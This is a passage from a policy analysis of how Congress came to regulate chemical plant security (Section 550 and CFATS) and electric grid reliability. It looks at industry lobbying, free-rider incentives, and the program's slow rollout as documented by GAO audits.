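In March 2003, twelve senior officials met to finish the bill. According to Type Investigations, Philip Perry, general counsel of the White House budget office and Vice President Dick Cheney's son-in-law, arrived late and told them that the administration would not support giving EPA power over chemical plant security. He said the bill would be "dead on arrival" in Congress. According to Whitman, the White House opposed it because industry had told the White House that EPA was coming.

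This account relies heavily on Whitman and Bostock, who lost the argument. Perry's forecast was also plausible. Senate Republicans had just helped stop one bill that put EPA in charge, and Inhofe now chaired the committee that would handle the next one. Senator Susan Collins of Maine said in 2005 that Whitman herself blamed both congressional opposition and "tepid" support from the administration.

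Other insiders suggest that the White House had little interest in any law. Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security aide to the president, said the White House thought companies understood the dangers best. James Carafano of the conservative Heritage Foundation, who followed the bills, said the White House was afraid to push for a law because supporters of safer technology might take over the bill.

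A lack of legal authority cannot fully explain the inaction, because the government already had clear authority over the security of chemicals in transit. Falkenrath testified that the government had made no significant use of that authority since 2001, and he accepted part of the blame for the lack of progress on chemical security.

Corzine reintroduced his bill in January 2003 with only a few technical changes, according to Government Executive's *Senator reintroduces chemical plant security bill* (2003). Inhofe wrote a rival bill with the administration's help. Government Executive's *Bush not doing enough to protect chemical plants, critics contend* (2003) compared the two bills and reported that Inhofe's would not have required companies to send their plans to the government or consider safer chemicals. Inhofe scheduled a committee vote on his bill in May, found that he lacked the support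 to pass it, and put it aside for a highway bill.

That October, the committee approved a weaker bill than Corzine's, according to Government Executive's *Sen. Jon Corzine* (2004). The bill required plants to send security plans to the new Department of Homeland Security. Corzine called that change constructive but still thought the bill inadequate. President Bush said in September 2003 and March 2004 that he supported uniform standards for chemical plants, but neither chamber passed a bill.

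### From the Collins-Lieberman bill to a spending law

Collins reopened the question in 2005 as chair of the Senate's homeland security committee. At her hearing on April 27, Falkenrath told senators that the most dangerous chemical sites had not become significantly less vulnerable since September 11. He proposed a full federal inventory, risk-based tiers with standards for each, company certifications, government inspections and heavy penalties. He said he had no doubt the government would go at least that far after an attack that killed thousands. By then a blackout had given Congress a reason to act on the grid, but no comparable disaster had happened at a chemical plant.

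The administration changed its position that June. Robert Stephan of the Department of Homeland Security told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that voluntary efforts had left gaps and that the department was assessing the need for regulation (*Is the Federal Government Doing Enough to Secure Chemical Facilities*, 2005). He wanted rules that focused on the riskiest sites, recognized what companies had already done, and set required results but let companies choose how to achieve them.

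Falkenrath had suggested more specific requirements that an inspector could easily check, such as the height of fences and the number of guards per acre. But Stephan argued that if every plant had to follow the same detailed rules, attackers could predict the plants' defenses. Durbin repeated the point when testifying for ACC that July.

Collins and Joseph Lieberman, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote a compromise bill, S. 2145, that had no safer-technology requirement and did not override state law. Lieberman had tried and failed to add that requirement. Industry allies also failed to add provisions overriding state law and banning later safer-technology amendments. The committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2006. Inhofe then placed a hold on it, an objection that can keep a bill from reaching the Senate floor, because he thought the bill could lead to a safer-technology mandate.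 Type Investigations reported that the White House did not ask him to lift the hold.

The House had its own bill, H.R. 5695, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Act. A subcommittee held a hearing on it on June 29, 2006, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *H.R. 5695, Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Act of 2006* (2007). The full committee later approved a version, but the bill did not become law either.

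The provision that passed began as a Senate amendment to the Department of Homeland Security's annual spending bill, giving the department temporary authority over chemical plants. Perry, by then the department's general counsel, reworded the provision and helped get it into the final text, according to Type Investigations. On September 8, Secretary Michael Chertoff asked Congress for the authority to regulate, according to CISA's *How It All Began* (2022). The spending bill became law on October 4, with the provision as section 550.

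The grid's reliability law had stalled inside larger energy bills. Section 550 was also part of a larger bill, but that bill funded a department that Congress could not leave without money. Attaching Section 550 to it avoided the hold on the Collins-Lieberman bill, and meant that Congress set the terms of a new regulatory program in a few paragraphs.

| Bill | Regulator | Safer technology | Outcome |
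|---|---|---|---|
| Corzine's S. 1602, as amended in July 2002 | EPA | Part of each plan, where practicable | Approved 19–0 in committee, no Senate vote |
| Inhofe's bill, as of August 2003 | Homeland Security | No duty to consider it | Committee approved a revised bill in October 2003, not enacted |
| Collins-Lieberman S. 2145, June 2006 | Homeland Security | No requirement | Approved unanimously in committee, then held by Inhofe |
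| Section 550, October 2006 | Homeland Security | Department may not require any specific measure | Enacted for three years |

### What section 550 required

Section 550 gave the secretary of homeland security six months to issue "interim final regulations", which could take effect without the usual period for public comment. The regulations had to set "risk-based performance standards" and require vulnerability assessments and site security plans. They applied only to facilities the secretary judged to "present high levels of security risk". The department could inspect plants and close any that repeatedly failed to comply, and its authority lasted three years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Facility Security* (2006).

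Congress exempted drinking water and wastewater plants, as well as port facilities that the Coast Guard already regulated. The Center for Public Integrity later found that the exemptions covered about 2,400 water treatment facilities and most oil refineries. The law also barred citizens from suing to enforce it, so outsiders could not force the department to act if it was slow or lenient.

The three-year limit let Congress give the department power without settling the larger arguments, because both sides could hope for better terms at renewal. But the program would end if they could not agree on those terms.

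### Which agency should be in charge?

EPA at first seemed the obvious agency to regulate chemical plant security. It already collected accident plans from the 15,000 sites and knew more about chemical safety than any other regulator. The president's July 2002 homeland security strategy named it as the lead agency for the chemical industry. Environmental groups also pointed out that EPA was already operating, while the Department of Homeland Security did not yet exist.

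Industry groups replied that protecting plants from terrorists was a security job and that Corzine's bill would "splinter" it between two agencies. Inhofe said EPA staff had leaked industry information before, and that a leaked security plan could help an attacker.

Companies also expected EPA to be a tougher regulator. "You give them an inch, they take 10,000 miles," a Farm Bureau lobbyist told reporters. When EPA asked to tour plants late in 2002, at least two companies refused. After the industry complained, the White House moved responsibility to Homeland Security early in 2003. The new department had no authority to require better security and no money or staff to inspect plants, so the move temporarily reduced federal oversight of chemical companies.

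Corzine gradually gave up on having EPA run the program. By the spring of 2003, his bill kept EPA in charge of the regulations but let Homeland Security decide whether a plant's plan was good enough, according to Fox News' *Chemical Security Soon to Take Hill Focus*. By August, the bill gave the program to Homeland Security. Section 550 therefore put into law a choice both sides had accepted three years earlier.

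### May the government require safer technology?

The best argument for requiring safer technology is that it limits the harm even if security fails. Representative Joe Barton of Texas, who opposed new regulation, said it was "physically impossible" to make a large industrial site terrorist-proof, because enough determined attackers could overwhelm any affordable defense. If he was right, some attacks could get past fences and guards, and storing less chlorine would reduce the harm they caused. A former EPA official said the agency wanted companies to ask, for example, whether a plant storing six months' supply of a chemical could manage with one month's.

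The industry's best argument was that a requirement to be "safer" has no clear limit. A plant can almost always hold less of a chemical or use a different process, so regulators could keep second-guessing how a company makes its products. Rob McArver of the Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association said that even a duty to consider alternatives would create "too big a door for federal micromanagement". The industry and the administration also feared lawsuits against companies that failed to adopt a safer method, according to HuffPost's *Bush, Industry Block Anti-Terror Regulations For Chemical Plants*. Industry officials had told GAO that reducing chemicals or changing processes might only move the danger elsewhere.

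These two positions were closer than the rhetoric suggested. By 2003, Corzine was asking only that companies consider alternatives. To get around the dispute, Falkenrath proposed in 2005 that the government publish its criteria for each risk tier and set stricter standards for the higher tiers. A company could then avoid some of the cost by making its plant less dangerous, without the government telling it which chemical to use.

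Section 550 did not mention safer technology, which the Congressional Research Service listed among the questions the law had not addressed. In practice the industry won, because the department could not require any specific security measure, including a switch to a safer chemical. It could only judge whether the measures a plant chose met the standard.

Section 550 also exempted wastewater plants, including some where a safer substitute for chlorine already existed. A large plant in Washington, D.C., had voluntarily switched to high-strength bleach soon after September 11.

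### Should federal law override state rules?

New Jersey made preemption a practical question. It had refineries and chemical plants along its main highway, and Corzine said several were in the most densely populated part of the state. In November 2005, acting governor Richard Codey stopped waiting for Congress and ordered the 43 riskiest plants to prepare security plans and review possible safer technologies. The industry had spent four years keeping such requirements out of federal law.

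Companies argued that a patchwork of state rules would be a burden, and Chertoff warned in March 2006 that letting states pass stricter laws could expose businesses to "ruinous liability". Companies with plants in many states do have a real interest in meeting one standard. But an attack would harm people living near the plant, and a state with crowded industrial areas may reasonably want more protection than Congress is willing to require everywhere. Congress had already compromised on this for the grid in 2005, when section 215 let states keep reliability rules that did not conflict with federal ones.

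Section 550 did not mention preemption, but the department's proposed regulations, published in late December 2006, claimed the power to override conflicting state rules. Collins accused the department of creating regulatory powers "out of whole cloth". Type Investigations pointed out that Perry had argued that one clause in the Clean Air Act did not let EPA regulate plants, yet now read preemption into a law that did not mention it.

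New Jersey's members of Congress then also tried to protect the state's rules through spending bills. They added language to an Iraq war funding bill, which Bush vetoed, and the House included it in the replacement bill. Congressional leaders removed it at the request of Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, whose staff said he was acting for the White House. By June 2007, the House and Senate versions of the next homeland security spending bill both contained similar language, but Bush still opposed it.

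## Why did both industries ask for binding rules, and did their support bring the laws about?

In the summer of 2002, ACC led the campaign against Senator Corzine's plant security bill. By the following March, it was urging Congress to pass a chemical security law. NERC had been asking for a grid reliability law since the late 1990s. Both organizations had business reasons to want federal rules, and both got most of what they asked for. It is less clear that their support produced the laws, since ACC waited more than three years for its law and NERC more than six.

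### Why the chemical companies changed sides

In 2002, the industry objected partly to EPA, not to all federal oversight. Chemical, farm, oil and other trade groups ran an advertisement calling for oversight by the Department of Homeland Security instead, according to *Chemical Reaction*. After the November elections, Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress, and draft proposals put the new department in charge of inspections. By March 2003, ACC was backing the Republican leaders' approach, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Chemical industry endorses government plant security reports* (2003).

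ACC had been asking for a law for eight months when, in November of that year, a correspondent for the CBS program "60 Minutes" walked through a chemical plant unchallenged. That embarrassment came too late to explain the industry's change of position, although EHS Today's *Chemical Industry Admits Security Lapses Unacceptable; Legislation Needed* (2003) presented the industry's response as a reversal. In early 2005, Bulk Transporter's *ACC backs chemical security legislation* (2005) called ACC's support "longstanding".

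ACC gave its fullest explanation in July 2005, when Durbin told senators that its 128 member companies were paying for security that other companies could skip. ACC could expel a member, but it could not make other companies spend money on security. ISHN's *Chemical manufacturers call for tougher security steps* (2005) gave a "level playing field" as ACC's reason for moving from voluntary to mandatory measures.

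Members also wanted credit for what they had already spent. They had bought their upgrades without knowing what a federal law would require, so a regulator might have made them pay twice. Durbin asked Congress to let the department recognize work done under the Security Code, as the Coast Guard already did, and said ACC wanted nothing "less stringent than everybody else". Six Republican senators had raised the same concern in their September 2002 letter against Corzine's bill.

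ACC also wanted to avoid a separate set of rules in every state, although it had supported the chemical security laws that Maryland and New York had passed. A law would make companies write down their weaknesses, and ACC wanted those documents kept secret. Durbin argued that a law that let the public see them would be worse than no law.

ACC would not accept government review of a company's choice of chemicals and processes. Durbin argued that engineers had no agreed way to measure how inherently safe a plant was, and that past choices had gone wrong. Engineers once considered chlorofluorocarbons safer because they made fire or explosion less likely, before learning that they could damage the ozone layer. He also pointed out that seven of the ten ACC plants GAO had visited included process changes among their security improvements. That supports his claim that companies make such changes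 without an order, but it also shows that such changes are often feasible.

### Why utilities wanted someone to punish them

NERC based its case for binding rules on its members' behavior. In *Senate testimony* that June, its general counsel, Cook (2001), said NERC was seeing more violations of its rules, and more serious ones. The previous summer, some operators had left equipment loaded above its known safe limits for long periods. Some companies had decided that breaking the rules cost less than following them, and others were taking power from the network without arranging for it.

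In a June 2000 Senate debate on a reliability bill, a senator described a Midwestern utility that had taken power it had no right to during a heat wave the summer before, without telling the other utilities (Congressional Record, 2000). The senator said the utility came close to endangering service in several states and paid no penalty.

Competition raised the rewards for this behavior. Thomas reported an industry estimate that power transactions between regions rose from 25,000 to 2 million between 1995 and 2000. Over roughly the same decade, according to Cook, demand grew by 2.7 percent a year but the length of high-voltage lines grew by only 0.75 percent. More sellers were competing for space on nearly the same lines, and some in the industry had begun suggesting that NERC relax its limits. Utilities could also no longer count on recovering their reliability spending from customers.

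Antitrust risk was probably a less important reason for seeking binding rules. Competitors who agree on rules and then punish a company for breaking them can be sued under antitrust law. The bill the Senate debated in 2000 would have presumed that activities under the new law complied with antitrust law, unless someone proved otherwise. But Cook gave senators seven reasons why the voluntary system would fail, and antitrust was not among them.

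NERC did not want FERC to write the rules. Cook, who worked for NERC, argued that FERC lacked the technical staff, had no jurisdiction over about a third of the country's transmission facilities, and could not dictate rules to Canadians. These points were sound, but they also served NERC's interests.

NERC first tried to get binding rules without a law. In 2001, seven of its ten regional councils signed or agreed to sign contracts to enforce its standards, and the councils had to persuade their members to accept fines. Thomas noted that a council could do nothing if a member refused. The companies most likely to break the rules were therefore free to stay out. Western utilities already had a similar arrangement. Kelly (2001), a FERC staff member, told senators that FERC could enforce such contracts against the companies it regulated, but that cases against city utilities or federal power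 agencies might have to go to another forum, such as a state court.

The contracts also drew objections. The southeastern regional council reportedly voted against them. State utility commissions wanted the right to opt out of particular standards. Craig Glazer of PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid operator, warned that NERC could become a regulator "that doesn't have accountability". The independent power producers' association said it preferred legislation.

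Some buyers and suppliers of power had a reason to delay a separate reliability law. An engineer at the rural cooperatives' association told Thomas that these buyers and suppliers feared it would take "much of the steam out of" the larger bills to restructure the industry, which they wanted more.

### A worked example of free riding

A simple example shows why a company might ask the government to regulate it. Suppose an industry has ten companies, and each has a 10 percent chance of a serious security failure each year. Each could eliminate its risk by spending $3 million a year, though real security only reduces risk. A failure at any one company costs the industry $100 million in lost public trust or, for utilities, in damage across the shared network. That cost falls equally on all ten companies, so each loses $10 million.

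A company that spends nothing adds an expected $10 million a year to the industry's losses (10 percent of $100 million). It bears only $1 million of that, so spending $3 million to avoid the loss would leave it worse off, whatever the other companies do.

| What the other nine companies do | Yearly cost if this company spends | Yearly cost if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| None of them spend | $12 million | $10 million |
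| All of them spend | $3 million | $1 million |
| All of them spend, and a rule penalizes violators | $3 million | $3.5 million |

All ten companies face the same choice, so none of them spend, and each loses $10 million a year. If all ten spent, each would lose only $3 million a year.

The last row adds a $5 million fine and inspectors who catch half of the violators. The expected fine of $2.5 million raises the expected cost of skipping security to $3.5 million, so the company's best choice is to comply. A $3 million fine would be too small, because it would raise the expected cost to only $2.5 million. This is what Mitch and colleagues mean when they write that security regimes try to change companies' calculation of costs and benefits.

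An association's code binds only some of the companies. If it binds three of the ten, each of the three pays $3 million for its own security and still expects to lose $7 million because of the other seven, for the same $10 million total as before the code. The seven outsiders spend nothing, and their expected losses fall from $10 million to $7 million each.

A law binding all ten would cut everyone's cost to $3 million. Each member would save $7 million and each outsider $4 million, so members would have more reason to lobby for the law. An outsider would do best if the law exempted it and bound everyone else, which would cut its cost to $1 million.

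The result depends on how much of the damage falls on other companies. If the company that failed bore half of the $100 million, its expected loss would be $5 million, and it would buy the $3 million of security without a rule. Chemical companies probably bear a larger share of the damage than utilities do, because an attack would destroy their own plants, so the free-rider argument for binding rules is stronger for the grid.

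The example also leaves out the plant's neighbors. Suppose each company could switch to a safer chemical for another $5 million a year, which would protect the neighbors but save the industry nothing. The neighbors would want the law to require the switch, but the companies would not. So a company can sincerely want a binding rule and still fight a stricter one.

A rule also need not cover every company. A small warehouse with a 1 percent chance of causing the same $100 million loss would spend $3 million to prevent an expected $1 million of damage. Small businesses such as propane dealers had some reason to resist the broad 2002 bill, and ACC asked for standards that varied with risk.

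### What they asked for and what they got

The table compares Durbin's 2005 requests with section 550, the 2006 chemical security law, and compares the grid coalition's proposal with section 215. For the grid, it uses S. 2071, the bill the Senate passed in 2000, as printed in the Congressional Record (2000) that July.

| Industry | Request | What the law provided |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | National standards that set results and leave methods to companies | Yes, and the department could not require any particular measure |
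| Chemical | Vulnerability assessments and security plans | Yes, at high-risk plants, with exemptions for water facilities and regulated ports |
| Chemical | Homeland Security as inspector and enforcer | Yes |
| Chemical | Credit for work under the Security Code | Partly: the department could approve a private program that met federal requirements |
| Chemical | Protection of security information | Yes, similar to the protection for port facilities |
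| Chemical | One national rule instead of many state rules | Left unsettled |
| Chemical | No government review of safer technology | Yes, in effect, since the department could not require it |
| Grid | Binding rules for all users and operators of the bulk power system | Yes, in the contiguous United States |
| Grid | An independent, industry-based organization to write the rules, with FERC supervising | Yes |
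| Grid | Enforcement through regional bodies | Yes |
| Grid | Existing rules made binding before the new organization was certified | No |
| Grid | Standards that take effect if FERC misses its deadline | No |
| Grid | A presumption that the work complies with antitrust law | No such clause in section 215 |

The American Chemistry Council (ACC) got much of what it asked for. ACC's *The Race for Chemical Security* (2008) claimed that the law "reflected many of ACC's views", and the table supports this, although a trade association has reason to exaggerate its influence. ACC's largest disappointment was over state rules. The law would also expire in three years, a limit that was not on Durbin's list of requests.

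Credit for the Security Code helped companies less than they had hoped. In March 2012, a Dow executive speaking for ACC was still asking Congress to let accredited private auditors inspect lower-risk plants, possibly through the code, according to Painting & Coating Industry's *Chemical Industry Calls for Improved Implementation of Chemical Security Program* (2012).

The final law kept the grid coalition's basic design but left out important clauses, including a deadline for FERC. Under the 2000 bill, a standard would have taken effect automatically if FERC did not rule on it within 60 days of the comment period, or within a possible 90-day extension. FERC later took almost a year to act on NERC's first standards and held back 24 of them. With such a deadline, some of those 24 could have become law because FERC had not ruled in time.

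Independent power companies had their own complaint about the old system. Jim Stanton, who handled compliance for the generating company Calpine, wrote in POWER's *Mandatory reliability rules are coming. Are you ready to comply?* that smaller users had often seen "business agendas embedded in the standards". He thought FERC's supervision would help but expected the big utilities to keep dominating the regional councils. Calpine competed with those utilities, so he was not neutral, but the Energy Department's advisers and NERC's own panel had also wanted a more independent body.

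### Did companies back weak rules to avoid strict ones?

Environmental groups thought ACC was trying to escape regulation. NRDC's *Bush's Voluntary Plan for Chemical Security* accused ACC of promoting the Security Code as an alternative to standards set by law. Even after ACC began asking for a law, a skeptic could argue that it wanted a mild one to prevent a strict one.

The timing fits this reading. ACC fought a bill that gave EPA power over plants' processes, then supported legislation once a friendlier Congress was writing it. Senator Inhofe soon offered a milder bill, though it still included stiff penalties, according to the National Center for Public Policy Research's *Inhofe Makes “Chemical Security” From Terrorists a Top Priority* (2003).

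ACC's support was also conditional. In December 2005, its president, Jack Gerard, called four years "simply too long to wait" for a federal law. But ACC objected in the same statement to parts of the new Senate bill, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *American Chemistry Council Addresses Proposed Security Legislation* (2005). At one hearing on federal rules, three industry representatives gave what EHS Today called "qualified backing", and much of the discussion was about safer technology.

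But by 2003 a strict federal law had become less likely. Corzine's bill had failed in a Democratic Senate, and Republicans now controlled both chambers. ACC could have avoided regulation by leaving Congress deadlocked, yet it spent three more years asking for a law with inspections and penalties that would apply to its own members. Its members were already paying for the Security Code, so a law that made competitors pay too was worth more to them than no law.

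The state laws complicate this argument, because a mild federal law that overrode them would have removed the threat of orders like New Jersey's. ACC supported the Maryland and New York laws, so it did not oppose every state rule, but Maryland's law mirrored ACC's own code.

The skeptical reading therefore explains the terms ACC wanted better than it explains why ACC wanted a law at all. The free-rider problem is a good explanation for wanting a law, and ACC could have had both motives. When the federal program was in trouble in 2012, ACC asked Congress to fix it rather than end it, which also suggests that its support was not just a tactic.

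For the grid, the skeptical reading fits 1968, when utilities founded NERC in place of a federal law, much better than it fits 1999. By 1999, utilities faced no stricter bill to head off, and they could have kept the voluntary system by doing nothing.

NERC's coalition also included groups that had little reason to want weak rules, such as the national associations of state utility regulators and consumer advocates. The industry's self-interest showed mainly in its insistence on writing the standards itself. NERC also stood to gain legal power and a secure source of funding.

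### What made Congress act

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that major policy changes become possible when a recognized problem, a workable proposal and favorable politics come together, usually only briefly. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that a disaster's influence depends partly on whether organized groups are ready to use it to promote a policy.

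Comparing the years when Congress passed these laws with the years when it did not gives a rough test of these ideas.

| Sector and period | Recent disaster | Industry position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 1967–68 | Blackouts of 1965 and June 1967 | Founded NERC as an alternative | No law |
| Grid, 1999–2002 | Western blackouts of 1996 | Broad support | Senate passed a bill in 2000, no law |
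| Grid, 2003–05 | Blackout of August 2003 | Broad support | Section 215 |
| Chemical plants in ports, 2002 | September 11 | ACC supported the ports bill | Maritime security law |
| Other chemical plants, 2001–02 | September 11 | ACC opposed Corzine's bill | No law |
| Other chemical plants, 2003–05 | September 11, no attack on a plant | ACC supported a law on its own terms | No law |
| Other chemical plants, 2006 | September 11, no attack on a plant | ACC supported a law on its own terms | Section 550 |

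The 1965 blackout was not enough to bring about binding rules. According to Kelly, federal regulators told the president within a month that no single state could effectively regulate an interstate network and that the government's responsibility needed reevaluation. Congress had a bill by 1967, but utilities offered a voluntary council instead, and no organized group inside the industry was pushing for the law.

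In 2000, by contrast, the grid bill had strong industry support but no recent disaster behind it. The Senate still passed it on June 30 without objection, but it then stalled in the House. Oil & Gas Journal's *Electricity legislation goes to US House* (2000) attributed the delay to a disagreement involving Thomas Bliley, who chaired the House Commerce Committee.

The 2003 blackout then helped bring about the 2005 law, though people have disagreed about how much it changed. FERC's *Reliability Explainer* says the blackout led policymakers and industry representatives to argue for mandatory rules, and that Congress passed the law as a result, but many of them had argued for such rules years earlier. Massey, Fleishman and Doyle (2004), writing in an energy law journal, more accurately said that the blackout had brought "a sense of urgency" to a lingering debate.

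At a Senate hearing on NERC's plans for preventing more blackouts, the chairman called the August 14 blackout the latest reminder that "voluntary reliability rules did not work" (*Senate Hearing 108-444*). But versions of the reliability section were already in broad energy bills by 2001, and such a bill might eventually have passed without a blackout. The blackout probably made the section very hard to remove and delay harder to defend, but Congress still took two years to pass it.

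In 2002, after the September 11 attacks, Congress passed a security law for ports but none for most chemical plants. Durbin testified that ACC had supported the ports law throughout, and ACC fought Corzine's chemical security bill that same year. This suggests that industry opposition mattered a great deal, though the bills also differed in other ways. The ports law dealt with ships and harbors and did not reopen the fight over safer chemicals.

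ACC's support after 2003 did not bring a law quickly, partly because companies, environmental groups and senators still disagreed about what it should require. The deadlock ended in 2006 without an attack on a plant. By then, the administration had decided to seek authority, New Jersey had adopted its own rules, and an annual spending bill offered a way around a senator's hold. Congress also left the hardest questions out of the text. A disaster in the industry was therefore not necessary, although September 11 had put plant security on Congress's agenda.

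Congress did not pass a law over the opposition of the industry's main association in any of these episodes. This is consistent with companies having something close to a veto, but it may overstate their influence, because associations also adjust their positions when they expect a law to pass. When GAO's report on plant security came out, EHS Today's *Terrorism Fears Fuel Support for Chemical Plant Security Law* said Congress was increasingly likely to pass some law that year, and ACC's spokeswoman said the group was working hard for one. ACC may have helped create that expectation, but it also had good reason to join the negotiations before others settled the terms.

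## How did the federal chemical security program perform?

Section 550 gave the Department of Homeland Security until early April 2007 to write security rules for high-risk chemical plants. The department published them on April 9, after taking public comments that Congress had not required, according to CISA. It did not approve its first plant security plan until more than five years later. The program became much faster after that, but the department never measured how much harder it had made the plants to attack.

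### One facility, from survey to inspection

In November 2007, the department listed 322 chemicals and set a threshold amount for each, according to an April 2013 GAO audit. The threshold for butane was 10,000 pounds, because attackers could release it and set it on fire. For oxygen difluoride, a toxic gas, it was only 15 pounds, because a thief could use it as a weapon. A warehouse with 20,000 pounds of butane and 40 pounds of oxygen difluoride would have exceeded both thresholds, so it would have had to register on a federal website and fill out a survey called the Top-Screen, listing its location, its chemicals and their quantities.

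The department ran the answers through models of three kinds of attack:

- **Release.** An attacker releases the chemical at the site, and the model estimates the risk to people nearby.
- **Theft or diversion.** An attacker steals the chemical, or has it sent to the wrong place, and uses it wherever it would do the most harm.
- **Sabotage.** An attacker takes the chemical away and mixes it with water to make a toxic cloud, and the model estimates the risk to a medium-sized American city.

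Most of the roughly 40,000 facilities that had sent in information went no further in the process. By January 2013, the department considered about 4,400 of them high-risk. It had given 3,495 of those a final place in one of four tiers, with 117 in Tier 1, the most dangerous, and 1,932 in Tier 4.

About 90 percent of these facilities were regulated under CFATS because someone could steal their chemicals and use them elsewhere, though the fight in Congress had mostly concerned toxic clouds drifting over neighborhoods. The exemptions for water plants and ports probably contributed to the focus on theft, since they excluded many sites with large quantities of toxic or flammable chemicals.

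If the warehouse was assigned a tier, it had to complete a vulnerability assessment identifying its critical equipment and storage areas and how an attacker might reach them. In the program's early years, the department reviewed this assessment before settling the tier. Later, it assigned the tier first, and the facility then submitted its assessment and security plan, according to an August 2018 GAO audit.

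The site security plan had to explain how the warehouse would meet the 18 performance standards that applied to it. The standards covered fences and access control, but also areas such as incident response, record keeping and security training, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). The warehouse could choose its own methods, such as fencing the whole property or keeping the oxygen difluoride in a locked cage with an alarm. Officials told GAO that at a large campus, inspectors would probably advise against a perimeter fence and suggest barriers around the chemicals instead.

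The department first reviewed the plan on paper. If the plan looked adequate, the department sent a letter of authorization, and inspectors visited to check that the description was accurate and the measures sufficient. The department could approve the plan only after this inspection. Inspectors then returned periodically to check whether the warehouse was following the plan. If it was not, the department could order it to fix the problem and fine it if it refused.

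### What CFATS shared with the industry's code

A facility could submit an "alternative security program," written by the company or an industry organization, in place of the standard plan. The department had to judge the program to be as protective as the regulation required. A trade association could therefore write a template for its members, but each facility that used it still had to satisfy the department and was still subject to inspection.

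This was the main legal opening for the American Chemistry Council's Security Code, and the rest of the program also resembled the code. Both sorted sites into four tiers, required a vulnerability assessment, and let the company choose its upgrades. The department did not necessarily copy the code, because both drew on common security practice. The program and the code differed more in who made the judgments.

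| | Security Code | CFATS |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to follow it | ACC members | High-risk facilities in any industry, with exemptions |
| Who ranked the sites | The company | The department |
| What a plan had to meet | 13 practices with no set level of security | 18 performance standards, scaled to risk |
| Outside check | One visit by a verifier the company chose, to confirm physical upgrades | Repeated visits by federal inspectors, who judged whether measures were sufficient |
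| Cybersecurity | Required, but exempt from outside verification | One of the 18 standards, open to inspection |
| Penalty | Expulsion from ACC | Orders, fines and closure |

By March 2012, CFATS was in serious trouble. That month, Timothy Scott, the Dow executive who testified for ACC, still called its "concept and basic design" "solid", Painting & Coating Industry reported. ACC had asked for a law of this kind, so its approval is unsurprising.

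### The memo of November 2011

In July 2011, a new director took over the division that ran CFATS, and her superiors asked her to assess it as an outsider would. She surveyed the staff, watched them review plans and read an internal study of the program. That November, she sent the responsible under secretary a memo, written in consultation with her deputy. Fox News published it on December 22, according to Security Magazine.

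The memo stated that the division had not approved any security plans or carried out any compliance inspections. GAO told a House subcommittee in July 2012 that the director blamed poor planning, weak internal controls and a workforce without the right skills. The division had hired people before establishing what jobs it needed done. It relied too heavily on contractors and had too few controls on official vehicles, purchase cards and travel. At a House hearing in 2012, the chairman noted that companies had submitted 4,200 plans and none had received final approval.

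The under secretary warned Congress that the memo was not a formal audit, lacked context and did not represent the department's position. Other officials who had seen drafts called it too negative but generally agreed with its content. They also said the memo omitted some of the division's work, such as its early screening, which had led many facilities to reduce their chemicals. By February 2012, inspectors had made 925 visits to help companies understand the rules. These objections affect how much blame the division deserved, but nobody disputed that it had approved no plans.

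Reviews were slow partly because section 550 barred the regulator from requiring any particular measure, so reviewers had to judge whether each plant's own mix of fences, guards, alarms and procedures was good enough. The division had given them no guidance on how to do this, so they treated the 18 standards as a checklist. In the memo, the director called this inconsistent with the intent of the law. A results-based rule gives companies more freedom, but the regulator needs people who can evaluate thousands of different solutions, and in 2011 the division had too few.

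The division tried two new methods. In the first, specialists in physical security, cybersecurity and chemicals read each plan in turn, then sent every plan to the same quality reviewer, who could not keep up. The division authorized only about 60 plans this way. In July 2012, it switched to teams whose members read different parts of a plan at the same time. When a team found a gap, it returned the plan immediately and sent an inspector to help the company fix it. The teams also stopped waiting for perfect plans and began authorizing plans with conditions, leaving some questions for the inspector's visit.

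### A backlog of seven to nine years

Between July and December 2012, the division approved 18 plans, all with conditions. From fiscal year 2007 through 2012, the department had dedicated about $442 million to the program. Officials expected to approve 30 to 40 plans a month from then on, and GAO worked out what that meant for the roughly 3,120 plans that reviewers had not yet started:

- At 40 a month, the work would take 78 months, or six and a half years.
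- At 30 a month, it would take 104 months, or more than eight and a half years.

GAO rounded this to seven to nine years. The estimate left out about 900 facilities still waiting for a final tier, and the later inspections to check whether companies were following their plans. GAO therefore expected the full system to take eight to ten years to put in place, on top of the six that had already passed.

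The estimate also left out background checks, because the department had not decided how companies should check workers against the government's terrorist watchlist. The department had withdrawn its request to the White House budget office for permission to collect the workers' information. Every plan approved in 2012 therefore had an unresolved condition on the background check standard.

### The explosion in West, Texas

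GAO published its estimate on April 5, 2013. Twelve days later, ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertilizer storage and distribution business in the town of West, Texas. The explosion killed 15 people and destroyed or badly damaged 193 homes. The company had not filed a Top-Screen, so the department did not know it should have been looking at the site.

Clearing the review backlog faster would not have prevented this failure, because CFATS depended on companies to recognize that they held a listed chemical and report it. A large manufacturer with a compliance department was likely to do this, but a small business that did not think of itself as a chemical company could easily miss or ignore the rule. About 37,000 facilities had reported by 2015. Officials told GAO they believed these were most of the facilities subject to the rule, but acknowledged that some might have failed to file.

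The explosion is weaker evidence about the security standards. They addressed attacks and theft, so they might not have prevented a fire or changed how the company stored its fertilizer. Even if the company had filed in 2007, its plan would probably still have been in the queue in April 2013.

Local emergency planners also had trouble learning which chemicals were in their area. In its 2018 audit, GAO found that more than 200 CFATS chemicals might not be covered by a separate law requiring companies to report their chemicals to local officials. The department had built an online system to share its data, but access was limited. GAO interviewed 15 local planning committees whose areas contained 373 high-risk facilities, and 13 of them had no access to the CFATS data in the system.

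### The 2014 law and faster reviews

In July 2014, Senator Tom Coburn of Oklahoma, the senior Republican on the homeland security committee, published a report arguing that there was little evidence the program was reducing risk. That December, Congress passed the Protecting and Securing Chemical Facilities from Terrorist Attacks Act, which replaced section 550. In carrying out the law, the department wrote an outreach plan for finding facilities that should have reported.

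The law also let facilities in Tiers 3 and 4 adopt specific measures from a federal list, which took less time to review than a plan of their own design. Falkenrath had proposed detailed rules of this kind in 2005, and industry had argued against them, but the law made them optional. GAO found in 2017 that few facilities had used this option.

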